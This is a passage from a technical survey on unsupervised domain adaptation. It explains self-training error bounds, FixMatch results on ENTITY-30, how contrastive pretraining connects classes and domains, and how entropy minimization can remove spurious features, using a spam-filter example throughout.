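minimize P_source( G(x) ≠ teacher's label for x ), subject to R(G) ≤ μ

where R(G) is the consistency penalty, averaged over an equal mix of source and target examples. The limit μ is large enough for the true labeling to satisfy it. Unlike in ordinary self-training, the teacher labels only source examples here, and the labels reach the target entirely through the consistency limit. An engineer who has true source labels can use them in place of the teacher's, which makes γ equal to 1.

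### The bound on target error

Under these conditions, Cai and colleagues prove that

target error ≤ max{ (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 } · 8rμ/γ

If c = 2, r = 2, γ = 0.6 and μ = 0.001, the first factor is 3 and the second is 2.67%, so the student mislabels at most 8% of the target examples, even if the teacher mislabels all of them. With true source labels, the bound falls to 4.8%. Lowering c to 1.5, the value for the normal mixture of Wei and colleagues, raises the original bound from 8% to 13.3%. Raising c above 2 doesn't lower the bound, because the first factor is never below 3.

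The bound is very sensitive to μ. It goes to zero as μ does, but in the example it reaches 100% once μ is 1.25%. For a teacher that is fairly accurate on the target, the theorem of Wei and colleagues gives a tighter bound. With a teacher error of 10%, c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, their bound is 5.2%. For the same μ, the bound of Cai and colleagues is at least 12%, even with r and γ at their best value of 1, which is higher than the teacher's error. The theorem of Cai and colleagues is therefore useful mainly when a shift has ruined the teacher's target predictions and the classes are very well separated.

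A variant of the theorem exempts small groups from expansion. Only groups that make up at least a share q of the whole population, and at most half of any pair, need to have enough neighbors. The bound becomes

target error ≤ ( 2 max{q, μ} + μ ) · 8r/γ

The published statement multiplies this by another μ, which would reduce the 8% in the example to 0.008%. The paper's lemmas do not support the extra factor, and its finite-sample version omits it. Even a modest exemption raises the bound substantially, to 56% in the example when q = 1%.

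The finite-sample version uses the margin technique of Wei and colleagues and adds terms that shrink as the number of unlabeled examples grows.

### Why few pairs end up with the wrong label

The majority label of a pair is the label that the student gives most often among the pair's examples where the student is consistent. All examples in the pair with another label form the minority set. The proof first shows that this set is small, then that the majority label is usually right.

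If a group contains every consistent example with certain minority labels, all its neighbors outside the group are inconsistent, because a consistent neighbor would have the same label as a member and would already belong to the group. Inconsistent examples make up at most a share μ of the mix. With c = 2, a group that makes up at most half of its pair has at least as many outside neighbors as members, so one such group from each pair adds up to at most μ in total. Two groups per pair are enough to hold all the consistent minority examples. Adding the inconsistent ones gives a minority set of at most 3μ, or 0.3% of the mix in the example. Since the source is half of the mix, that is at most 0.6% of the source.

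A wrong majority label makes the student disagree with the teacher more often. On S_i, the teacher predicts the true class at least 60 percentage points more often than any other class, so labeling all of S_i with a wrong class adds disagreements on at least 60% of it, compared with the true labeling. The student can offset these only on minority examples, which are at most 0.6% of the source. It cannot disagree with the teacher more than the true labeling does, because it is the minimizer. Pairs with a wrong majority label therefore hold at most 0.6%/0.6 = 1% of the source.

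With r = 2, those pairs hold at most 2% of the target. Minority examples in the other pairs add at most 0.6%, for a total of 2.6%. Cai and colleagues split the pairs into two sets and allow 4% error on each, which gives their larger figure of 8%. The theorem's constants are therefore looser than the argument requires, but the dependence on μ, r and γ is real.

### Bridging source and target with other data

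Sometimes no source message resembles a target message directly, but other mail lies between them. An email provider may have a large unlabeled archive in which business newsletters shade into club newsletters and these into private invitations. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to such a third dataset, U. For each pair, U must contain a region that covers both members and expands, and the consistency limit now applies to U. The bound is

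target error ≤ max{ (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 } · 4κrμ/γ

where κ is the largest factor by which any group of source or target examples is rarer in U than in its own domain. An equal mix of source and target has κ = 2, which gives the original theorem.

An archive's value therefore depends on its contents as well as its size. If messages like those in the home mailbox are a tenth as common in the archive as at home, κ is at least 10, and the bound in the example rises from 8% to 40%. Bridging is still worthwhile when source and target have no direct contact, because the original theorem then gives no bound. The extension also applies to training on several source domains, some of them unlabeled, if together they cover the target.

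### Missing and misleading connections

Without a sports club at the office or a bridging archive, the football messages are again isolated, and nothing in the student's objective determines their label. The student agrees with the teacher on office mail equally well, and is equally consistent, whether it marks all of the football messages as spam or none of them. The result therefore depends on how the network happens to behave far from its labeled data. The theorem excludes this case because the football messages form half of their pair and have no neighbors in the other half.

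A connection to the wrong class can be worse. Suppose some home messages are phishing attempts that imitate the invoices legitimate suppliers send to the office. Label propagation extends "not spam" from the invoices to the phishing messages, even if the teacher had classified the phishing messages correctly, because the objective ignores the teacher's target predictions. The true labeling is inconsistent wherever the two kinds of message are neighbors. The student cannot adopt it if the engineer sets the consistency limit below that level of inconsistency, and even with a higher limit, the objective does not favor it. The theorem gives no useful guarantee in either case, because contact involving just 2% of all messages raises the bound in the example to 160%.

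In the square example of Johansson and colleagues, each target quarter shares one edge with a source quarter of its own class and an equally long edge with a source quarter of the other class, so the right and wrong connections are equally strong. If B(x) is a disk of radius 0.01, the true labeling and the wrong rule are each inconsistent on 1% of the square. The expansion factor within a class is at most 1.02, because a whole quarter gains only a thin strip of neighbors. Even with perfect source labels, the bound exceeds 800%.

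Unlabeled data alone cannot show which connections are misleading. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for graph data when the engineer still has the source model but not the source data. Its method keeps a pseudo-label only if the source model is confident and neighboring examples agree. The selected labels are more likely right than wrong if the confidence threshold exceeds one half plus a limit on how far the true label probabilities differ between the domains. With a threshold of 0.95, that limit must be below 0.45. But no method can check the limit from unlabeled target examples, and the phishing messages could pass both the confidence and agreement tests.

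### FixMatch and the ENTITY-30 test

For their experiments, Cai and colleagues used FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from partly labeled data without a shift. FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabeled image, one with a weak augmentation, such as a flip, and one with strong distortions. The model's prediction on the weak version becomes a hard pseudo-label if its confidence reaches a threshold τ, and the model then trains to predict that label on the strong version:

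loss = loss on labeled images + λ · average over unlabeled images of [ 1 if confidence ≥ τ, otherwise 0 ] · ℓ( prediction on the strong version, pseudo-label )

The teacher and student are the same network, so the pseudo-labels change throughout training. The experiments used τ = 0.95 and λ = 10, along with distribution alignment, an extension that pushes the predicted class proportions toward those of the labeled data.

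The main test, ENTITY-30, consists of ImageNet photographs in 30 broad classes, such as insect and carnivore. Each class has eight subclasses, of which four chosen at random went to the source and the rest to the target. A model might learn "insect" from flies and then have to recognize leafhoppers. The split produced 157,487 labeled source images and 150,341 unlabeled target images.

FixMatch was compared with DANN and MDD, two methods that match the source and target distributions, an approach motivated by the divergence bound of Ben-David and colleagues. DANN trains features so that a second classifier cannot tell source from target, and MDD reduces a margin-based measure of the difference between the domains. Matching can fail when the mix of subpopulations changes. If motorcycles are more common in the target, making the feature distributions equal requires giving some of them the features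 of source examples that are not motorcycles, and the matching objective does not ensure that those examples belong to the same class as motorcycles.

All the methods began with features from SwAV, a pretraining method that clusters unlabeled images and trains a network to put different augmentations of an image in the same cluster. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the target.

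| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 91.9 | 56.7 ± 0.3 |
| DANN | 92.8 | 61.0 ± 4.6 |
| MDD | 92.7 | 64.0 ± 0.3 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 | 72.6 ± 0.5 |

FixMatch raised target accuracy from 56.7% to 72.6% and lost one point of accuracy on the source. But its 8.6-point lead over MDD probably overstates the benefit of consistency. FixMatch started from the finished source model and trained for another 30 epochs, while DANN and MDD trained for 30 epochs in total. Cai and colleagues also chose λ from three values but left DANN and MDD at their default settings. Without distribution alignment, FixMatch reached 68.5% target accuracy, and its lead fell to 4.5 points.

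The improvement over source training is better supported. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) trained networks from scratch on their own version of the ENTITY-30 task and chose settings using only source labels. FixMatch still raised target accuracy from 55.8% to 66.4%.

For shifts in visual style, Cai and colleagues first matched the distributions with MDD and then trained the model with FixMatch. Office-Home contains 15,500 pictures of objects as art, clip art, product images and real-world photographs. Average accuracy over its twelve shifts rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The shifts from clip art to product images and to photographs gained 3.2 points each, but the three shifts into clip art changed by 0.2, 0 and −0.2 points. On the smaller Office-31 dataset, average accuracy rose from 89.2%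 to 89.8%. *SPA++* (2025) uses a related combination, in which alignment within a domain helps a neighbor-based step produce more precise pseudo-labels.

### From the theorem to the experiment

These experiments test whether consistency training helps after a change of subpopulations, but not whether the theorem's conditions hold. Cai and colleagues did not measure c, μ, γ or r, or identify which source subclass might pair with which target subclass. They expected SwAV features to bring related subclasses together, which would explain the gain, but did not test this separately. The SwAV network had also been trained on unlabeled images from all of ImageNet, including the target subclasses.

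The theorem's claim that the teacher can be wrong on the whole target also remains untested. The source model was right on 56.7% of the target images, far above the 3% expected from guessing among about 30 classes. FixMatch relied on this accuracy because it trained on the model's confident target predictions. If those predictions had been wrong, FixMatch would have trained on the errors, while the student in the theorem would have ignored them.

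FixMatch also demands much less consistency than the theorem, since it compares only two random versions of an image. With μ at 0.1%, the theorem's student must give the same prediction throughout B(x) for 99.9% of the examples. Lang and colleagues object that this requires a student that is very robust to adversarial perturbations. They cite evidence that students correct their teachers without being trained for such robustness, and that this training has fairly limited value. Their relaxed condition is closer to what FixMatch encourages.

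### Changing proportions and confident mistakes

Distribution alignment is safe on ENTITY-30 because the classes are nearly equal in size in both domains, so the proportions it copies from the source are also right for the target. Office and home mail may have different proportions of spam. If half the office mail is spam but only 10% of the home mail is, a filter that exactly reproduces the office proportions marks half the home mail as spam and mislabels at least 40% of the home mail.

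Adaptation methods in general do worse when class proportions change. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested 13 methods, including FixMatch and DANN, on 560 pairs of source and target datasets built from images, text and tables. The methods often beat training on source data alone when class proportions stayed the same, but tended to fall below it when the proportions changed severely. Two corrections recovered much of the loss, often raising accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large changes in proportions. One balances the classes during training, using pseudo-labels in place of true labels on the target. The other reweights the final classifier by an estimate of the target proportions.

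Proportions within a class matter too. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyze a strong pretrained student that learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels. A minority group makes up a share η_ℓ of the teacher's labeled data and η_u of the unlabeled data. If the two shares are equal and there are enough pseudo-labels, the student always improves on the teacher. If they differ, the gain shrinks as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows, and the student may fail to improve. A change in either direction therefore reduces the gain, whereas the factor r in the earlier theorem increases only when a subpopulation becomes more common. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports compatible experiments, in which training on a weak teacher's labels rarely made as much use of the student's abilities after a shift as it did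 without a shift.

Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. FixMatch applies a similar filter throughout training. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that a higher threshold leaves fewer labeled examples and makes them less like the rest. Lang and colleagues' bounds for unlabeled examples may then no longer apply. No threshold removes confident mistakes, and according to *Trust Functions* (2026), these can completely destabilize a student's training under distribution shift.

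Recent methods therefore add pseudo-labels more gradually. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) adapts models that match images to text descriptions and can label images without training on the task. It starts with an equal number of pseudo-labels from each class, choosing those for which the top class scores well above the second, and then enlarges the set in stages. As in FixMatch, the student learns from strongly augmented images, but the labels come from a separate teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Selecting equal numbers from each class again assumes something about the target that the engineer may not know.

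A few labeled target examples would show whether adaptation had helped. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (Zhou, 2026) studies such a check for numerical predictions. The method learns a correction to a fixed predictor from some of the target labels and keeps it only if it lowers the loss on the rest. In a simulation with 20 labels and a perfect predictor, the unchecked correction had a mean squared error of 0.0335. The check rejected the correction in 65% of the runs and reduced the error to 0.0027. The check was less reliable with 20 input dimensions, 100 labels and a poor predictor. In that case, the error with the check was 1.007, slightly higher than the 0.994 for the predictor alone.

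## How pretrained features connect classes and domains

Cai and colleagues suggested that SwAV pretraining brings related source and target subclasses together, but they didn't test this. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied such pretraining without pseudo-labels and derived a condition under which a classifier trained only on source labels also works on the target. This condition matters for self-training too, because the pretrained features influence which of the first pseudo-labels are wrong and which examples a network treats as similar.

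### Contrastive pretraining and the augmentation graph

Contrastive pretraining trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called its features, without labels. The procedure makes two augmented versions of an image, such as two crops, called a positive pair, and adjusts the encoder to make their features similar. It also pushes apart the features of randomly drawn images, since otherwise the encoder could give every image the same features. For domain adaptation, the engineer pretrains the encoder on unlabeled images from both domains, then trains a classifier on its features with the source labels.

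HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, described this training with a graph. Each image is a node, and the edge between x and x′ has a weight equal to the probability that they form a positive pair:

w(x, x′) = average over original images z of A(x | z) · A(x′ | z)

Here A(x | z) is the probability that augmentation turns z into x. Edges can link quite different images because augmentation removes a lot of information. A crop may keep only 8% of an image, and color distortion can make a photograph look more like a drawing. The contrastive loss in this analysis is

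loss = −2 · (average of φ(x)·φ(x′) over positive pairs) + (average of (φ(x)·φ(x′))² over random pairs)

where φ(x) is the list of features. Minimizing the loss makes the products φ(x)·φ(x′) match the edge weights, up to scale, as closely as the number of features allows. An encoder with k features therefore keeps the k leading eigenvectors of the matrix of edge weights. An eigenvector assigns a number to every image in such a way that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the whole pattern, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the connections.

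Shen and colleagues sort the edges by whether the two images share a class and a domain:

- ρ is the weight between images of the same class and domain.
- α is the weight across domains, as between a clock photo and a clock sketch.
- β is the weight across classes, as between a clock photo and a butterfly photo.
- γ is the weight across both, as between a clock photo and a butterfly sketch. (It is unrelated to the margin γ of Cai and colleagues.)

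The condition is that ρ exceeds both α and β, and both α and β exceed γ. Augmentation must be less likely to change the class and the domain together than to change only one.

### Four images and their eigenvectors

The smallest example has one clock sketch, one butterfly sketch, one clock photo and one butterfly photo. The sketches are the labeled source domain, and the photos are the target domain. With the images in the order listed, the matrix of edge weights has the rows (ρ, β, α, γ), (β, ρ, γ, α), (α, γ, ρ, β) and (γ, α, β, ρ). Changing the weights changes the matrix's eigenvalues but not its four eigenvectors.

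In this example, ρ = 0.15, α = 0.05, β = 0.04 and γ = 0.01. Augmentation produces approximately these weights if it leaves an image's class and domain unchanged 76% of the time, changes only the domain 13% of the time, only the class 10%, and both 1%. The last column of the table gives the eigenvalues with the values of α and γ swapped.

| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Value | α and γ exchanged |
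|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β | 0.07 | 0.15 |

An encoder with three features keeps the constant, class and domain directions and drops the mixed one. The two sketches then differ only in the class direction, so a classifier trained on them has to use it. Both photos have the right sign in that direction, so the classifier labels them correctly. The domain direction still separates sketches from photos perfectly, but it has no effect on the classifier because both labeled sketches have the same value in that direction.

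After the exchange, the encoder drops the class direction and keeps the mixed one. The sketches again differ in a single direction, in which the clock sketch has the value 1 and the butterfly sketch −1. But the clock photo now has the value −1 and the butterfly photo 1. The classifier is right on both sketches, but as a teacher it would give every photo a wrong pseudo-label, like the wrong rule in the square example.

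### A theorem for many images

Shen and colleagues extend the example to K classes with n images in each combination of class and domain. They use the stochastic block model, a random graph that draws every edge independently, with probability ρ, α, β or γ depending on the kind of pair. If their condition holds, n is large enough and the encoder has K + 1 features, then with probability at least 0.999

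target error ≤ O( poly(K) / ( η⁴ · (min{α, β} − γ)² · n ) )

Here η, which must stay below (α − γ)/(8Kρ), is the strength of a penalty on large classifier weights, and poly(K) is some polynomial in the number of classes. If α is the smaller of α and β and η is at its limit, halving α − γ raises the bound 64-fold. Under the same conditions, some linear classifier can use the features to tell the two domains apart, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/n. The features therefore transfer even though they differ between domains, whereas DANN and similar methods are designed to make them alike.

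A second construction shows why the unlabeled target images matter. Four groups of images form a ring, each with one image from each of two classes, and only one group has labels. Augmentation connects only neighboring groups, so no augmented version of a labeled image resembles an image in the opposite group. Training on the labeled images alone doesn't constrain predictions for that group, and DANN can match the domains while swapping the group's two classes. Both methods therefore have optimal solutions that mislabel a third of the target images. Contrastive pretraining labels all of them correctly if α > β + γ, because the groups in between connect the opposite group to the labeled one. This resembles the bridging datasets of Cai and colleagues, except that here the connections act through the features.

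### Evidence from image benchmarks

Shen and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with DANN and with SENTRY, a self-training method that adjusts the entropy of target predictions according to whether they agree across augmentations. They pretrained with SwAV on three of the four benchmarks and with SimCLR, a similar method, on STL-10 → CIFAR-10. DomainNet, used here with 40 classes, contains sketches, paintings, clip art and photographs. Living-17 divides animal classes into source and target subclasses, as ENTITY-30 does. The table gives target accuracy in percent. For each method other than pretraining, it shows the better of the results with the method's standard augmentations and with the stronger ones used in pretraining.

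| Benchmark | Source training only | SENTRY | DANN | Contrastive pretraining | Pretraining with extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (12 shifts) | 37.7 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 51.7 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| ENTITY-30 | 52.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 75.4 | – |

Pretraining was about as good as the best alternative on two benchmarks and better on the other two. If anything, the comparison favored the alternatives, because Shen and colleagues chose the alternatives' settings by target accuracy but tuned SwAV without labels. Pretraining helped only when it included target images. On Living-17, SwAV pretrained on source images alone reached 62.7% accuracy, which was no better than ordinary source training. It reached 70.4% with target images alone and 75.1% with both.

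To estimate connectivity, Shen and colleagues took two groups of images, such as clock photos and clock sketches, and trained a classifier to tell their augmented versions apart. They used the classifier's test error as the estimate, because groups that overlap heavily after augmentation are hard to separate. On DomainNet, the average errors were 27.4% across domains (α), 32.9% across classes (β) and 25.1% across both (γ). On Living-17, they were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%. Both datasets satisfy the condition, although α exceeds γ by only 2.3 percentage points on DomainNet.

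They then fitted the formula

target accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 · (β/γ)^2.7

to SwAV's results on the 12 DomainNet shifts, after measuring each result against the worst shift with the same target. The formula explained 78% of the variation (R² = 0.78). The same kind of fit gave 0.79 and 0.60 for two other contrastive methods, and an average of only 0.21 for DANN and SENTRY, so the ratios do not simply measure how hard a shift is for any method. But the fit is less secure than its R² suggests. It has two free exponents and 12 data points, and these involve only six pairs of domains, because α and γ are the same in both directions. Shen and colleagues also fitted and evaluated the formula on the same shifts.

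Shen and colleagues got better evidence of cause and effect from an intervention on four classes of Living-17. They trained a classifier to recognize the domain, then pretrained a model only on the images whose domain the classifier was most certain about, which do least to connect the domains. At five subset sizes, this lowered target accuracy by 4% to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size. Pretraining on the images the classifier was least certain about did not cause the same loss, so selection by itself cannot explain the result. However, the four classes were those whose domains were easiest to tell apart, and the effect might have been smaller for the other 13.

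The features also fit the four-image example. A classifier using SwAV's DomainNet features to tell two domains apart within the same class had an error of 8%, compared with 14% for DANN's features. Telling two classes apart within a domain was about as easy, with an error of 7%. Shen and colleagues then trained separate linear classifiers to predict class on the source, class on the target, and domain. On DomainNet, the two class classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.19, so they relied on partly the same directions. Their similarity to the domain classifier was 0.018, about what two random directions would have in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the usual feature size for this type of network.

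### A weaker condition

The block model makes all images in a group interchangeable, which gives the graph a symmetry that real data lack. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result without assuming this symmetry or requiring that β exceed γ. Its key assumption is that target examples connect more strongly to source examples of their own class than to source examples of other classes.

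Let each class in each domain form a cluster, and define four quantities:

- s is the smallest share of its connections that any target example has with its own class in the source.
- d is the largest share that any target example has with another source class.
- o is the largest share of its connections that any example has outside its own cluster.
- h measures how well each cluster holds together. Any part of a cluster, up to half of it, must have at least a share h of its connections with the rest.

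The theorem requires s to be at least a constant times both d and o², and a constant of 8 is enough. Suppose bulldogs are in the target, and Brittany dogs and Persian cats in the source. If a bulldog image has 99% of its connections with other bulldogs, 0.5% with Brittany dogs and at most 0.06% with Persian cats, it meets the requirement. Under these conditions, and with enough features,

target error ≲ K/(o²h⁴) · exp( −constant · s·h²/o² )

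The proof follows a random walk that starts at a target image and moves along edges of the graph. If bulldogs have more connections to Brittany dogs than to Persian cats, a walk of suitable length is more likely to end among the Brittany dogs. The classifier in the theorem approximates these probabilities using the features. Longer walks help the classifier filter out noise, but after too many steps, where the walk ends depends little on where it began. The theorem therefore limits the length to s/(8o²), or six steps in the example.

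The four-image example shows why β matters less than α. If we swap the values of β and γ instead of those of α and γ, the encoder keeps the class direction (0.15) and the mixed direction (now 0.13) and drops the domain direction. A classifier that compares each photo with the two sketches still labels both photos correctly, because the class direction outweighs the mixed one. But its margin is proportional to 0.15 − 0.13 on the photos and 0.15 + 0.13 on the sketches, so the photos' margin is only a fourteenth as large. A high γ relative to β therefore makes the transfer fragile, while a high γ relative to α makes the classifier mislabel the photos.

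HaoChen and colleagues also contrast their condition with Cai and colleagues', which they read as requiring stronger connections across domains than across classes. Suppose the data are photos and sketches of dogs and cats. One task is to recognize the animal, with labels only for photos, and another is to recognize the style, with labels only for dogs. Connections across domains in one task are connections across classes in the other, so α can exceed β in at most one of them. Shen and colleagues had found that features could transfer in both settings, which HaoChen and colleagues' weaker condition allows.

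The theorem's classifier averages the source features of each class and compares target examples with these averages, giving more weight to directions in which the features vary strongly. With the same pretrained encoder, it reached 72.0% target accuracy on Living-17 and 65.1% on ENTITY-30, compared with 54.7% and 46.4% for a standard linear classifier. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed for transfer, but ordinary training on source labels did not use it. An engineer could switch to the averaging classifier before self-training and start with a more accurate teacher.

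### Why pseudo-labels depend on these connections

Label propagation works across domains when the links between them favor the right class. In Shen and colleagues' terms, α measures the connections that pass correct labels across the shift, and γ measures those that pass wrong ones. In the first version of the four-image example, five sixths of the connections between a clock photo and the sketches lead to the clock sketch. When the values of α and γ are swapped, only one sixth do. More rounds of self-training would not change these proportions, because they depend on the images and the augmentations.

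Contrastive pretraining can use weaker links than label propagation because it depends on the relative strength of connections. Even moderate contact between clocks and butterflies within a domain makes the bound of Cai and colleagues useless. In the theory of Shen and colleagues, the same contact raises β, but this does no harm as long as ρ stays larger than β.

Self-training can greatly reduce accuracy when it starts from poor features, as it did on some DomainNet shifts. Starting from networks trained only on source images, SENTRY raised target accuracy on seven of the 12 shifts and lowered it on five. On the shift from photographs to clip art, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 65.4%. On the shift from paintings to sketches, it fell from 16.6% to 1.9%, below the 2.5% expected from random guessing. The teacher's initial accuracy does not fully predict which shifts improve. Accuracy rose from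 20.7% to 43.0% on sketches to paintings, but fell from 22.8% to 2.1% on paintings to clip art. Much of the damage came late in training. When Shen and colleagues stopped each run at its best source accuracy, the shift from paintings to sketches ended at 20.2%, slightly above its starting point.

On the five shifts where SENTRY failed, SwAV pretraining reached between 25% and 57%. SENTRY was designed for networks pretrained on ImageNet, and it achieved state-of-the-art results on DomainNet from that starting point. This suggests that the starting features made the difference, but the comparison doesn't include SENTRY trained from SwAV features, which would test this directly. Even with good features, self-training may not help, because it can strengthen a spurious feature that pretraining has kept.

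### Natural shifts and current encoders

Pretraining helps much less on some natural shifts. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, estimated connectivity on two natural shifts. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from new hospitals, and SwAV pretraining raised accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%. In iWildCam, the task is to identify animals in pictures from new camera locations, and pretraining raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) only from 30.4 to 31.2. The estimates of α, β and γ were 0.160, 0.198 and 0.152 for Camelyon17, and 0.116, 0.071 and 0.076 for iWildCam. Only Camelyon17 satisfies the condition of Shen and colleagues, and Qu and Xie consider this consistent with the difference in results.

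The evidence for this explanation is weak. On iWildCam, β is only 0.005 below γ when both are averaged over 15 pairs of groups. The ratio α/γ is higher on iWildCam (1.53) than on Camelyon17 (1.05), even though the DomainNet formula gives this ratio by far the larger exponent and the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues requires it to be large. Two datasets with different metrics and very different numbers of classes are not enough to determine which ratio matters more. Qu and Xie's remedy, which doesn't depend on the answer, is to fine-tune the pretrained encoder with augmentations designed for the specific shift. For example, pasting an animal onto backgrounds from other cameras creates connections that cropping does not.

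Pathology encoders pretrained on large collections of tissue images still separate hospitals strongly. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on images of five cancer types from five medical centers. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. A linear classifier identified the center with about 99% accuracy from the features of three other encoders.

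Neighbors that share both cancer type and center count on both sides of this ratio, so it exceeds 1 exactly when neighbors of the same type from other centers outnumber neighbors of other types from the same center. In effect, it compares α with β. For a method that passes labels between neighbors, a ratio below 1 is a serious warning. De Jong and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbor classifier and found that, for one encoder, more than 95% of the closest neighbors that led to a wrong cancer type came from the same center as the misclassified image. A linear classifier could still transfer well if α and β both exceed γ, which the ratio leaves out.

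Larger encoders have not removed the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 pathology encoders by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no encoder was fully robust. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher, but correcting both the stain colors and the features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centers. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten pretrained encoders to make them more robust and tests them on data from 34 centers.

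*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) plots features from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, in two dimensions. It finds the features dispersed by domain and suggests that they may not be invariant enough to generalize. Shen and colleagues found that features can separate domains clearly and still transfer, which is a reason to doubt that inference.

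Features can also look aligned but fail to transfer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained their own CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles, including very simple line drawings called quickdraw. One model saw quickdraw images of some classes and other styles for all classes. It recognized 50.7% of new drawings from the classes it had seen drawn, but 1.7% from the other classes. Removing style names from the captions brought the final features of drawings and other images closer together, yet accuracy on drawings from the other classes fell to 0.7%. They traced the failure to earlier layers, where the network processed drawings largely separately from other images.

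Pretraining on more styles did help with sketches. Accuracy on the tested classes rose from 19.5% with mostly natural images to 30.1% when the training data also included other styles but no sketches. Adding sketches of other classes from the same label set lowered it slightly, to 28.1%, possibly because the model learned that a sketch must belong to one of those classes. Adding sketches of classes outside the label set instead raised it to 36.9%. A model also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%.

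Some recent self-training methods use a pretrained encoder as a fixed reference. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a student to detect objects in street scenes. On both source and target images, it also aligns the student's features with those of DINOv2, a large encoder pretrained without labels. This alignment separated the student's features for different classes more clearly in both domains. The benefit depends on how well DINOv2 connects the two domains.

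### Estimating connectivity without target labels

In the block model, every home message of a class has the same chance of a connection to office mail of that class, so the model rules out isolated groups, which matter most for the football club's messages. The theorem of HaoChen and colleagues allows more varied graphs but still excludes such groups by requiring either a minimum connection for every target example or that each cluster be well connected internally. Both theorems also assume that the encoder minimizes the contrastive loss over the whole population.

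The estimates are averages over many pairs of groups, so they can satisfy the condition even when individual classes violate it. They also depend on the classifier. When Shen and colleagues replaced DomainNet classifiers trained from scratch with fine-tuned CLIP models, the errors fell to 4.6% for α, 1.4% for β and 0.5% for γ. The condition still held, but α went from smaller than β to larger, and α/γ rose from 1.09 to 8.5. Neither ratio shows whether the data meet the factor of 8 in the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues, because classification errors are not edge weights.

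Like the expansion test of Lang and colleagues, the method needs true labels that an engineer does not have, in this case those of the target images. Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute. In the four-image example with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the classifier mislabels both photos. An engineer who trusted those labels would mistake each wrong-class connection for a same-class one, estimate α at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, and conclude that the condition holds.

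## How entropy minimization can remove a spurious feature

Besides good features, data often include spurious ones, which predict the label only in the source domain. Suppose long messages at the office are nearly always legitimate, but at home length is unrelated to whether a message is spam. A filter trained on office mail will treat length as evidence that a message is legitimate, so at home it will block some short private notes and let long advertisements through. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training on the home mail can drive the weight on such a feature to zero, even though the loss does not refer to that feature. As in the theorem of Wei and colleagues, the source domain matters only through the starting classifier, so the shift may be large. But the spurious feature must be independent of the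 label in the target domain, so the result does not cover spurious correlations that persist in the unlabeled data.

### The model and its loss

In the model, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each target input has a signal part x₁, whose distribution depends on y, and a spurious part x₂, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and is independent of both y and x₁. The classifier computes the score

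w·x = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and predicts its sign. The engineer doesn't need to know which part is spurious. The result also holds if a rotation has mixed the two parts, so that every input coordinate contains some of each.

Chen and colleagues replace the entropy of the prediction with the simpler loss exp(−|t|), where t is the score. This loss equals 1 at the decision boundary, 0.37 at a score of ±1 and 0.05 at ±3. It stays within a constant factor of the entropy, and training with either loss had the same effect in one of their experiments.

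Training starts from the source classifier and takes gradient steps on L(w), the average loss over the target inputs. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weights to length 1. Without this rescaling, doubling every weight would inflate the scores and lower the loss without changing any predictions. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists inflated scores among the shortcuts that can arise from entropy minimization in deep networks, along with a drift of all predictions toward one dominant class.

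### Why this is a form of pseudo-labeling

With hard pseudo-labels ŷ, the corresponding loss is exp(−ŷ w·x). If ŷ is the sign of the current score, then ŷ w·x equals |w·x|, so both losses have the same gradient at the current weights:

gradient = − average of [ ŷ · x · exp(−|w·x|) ]

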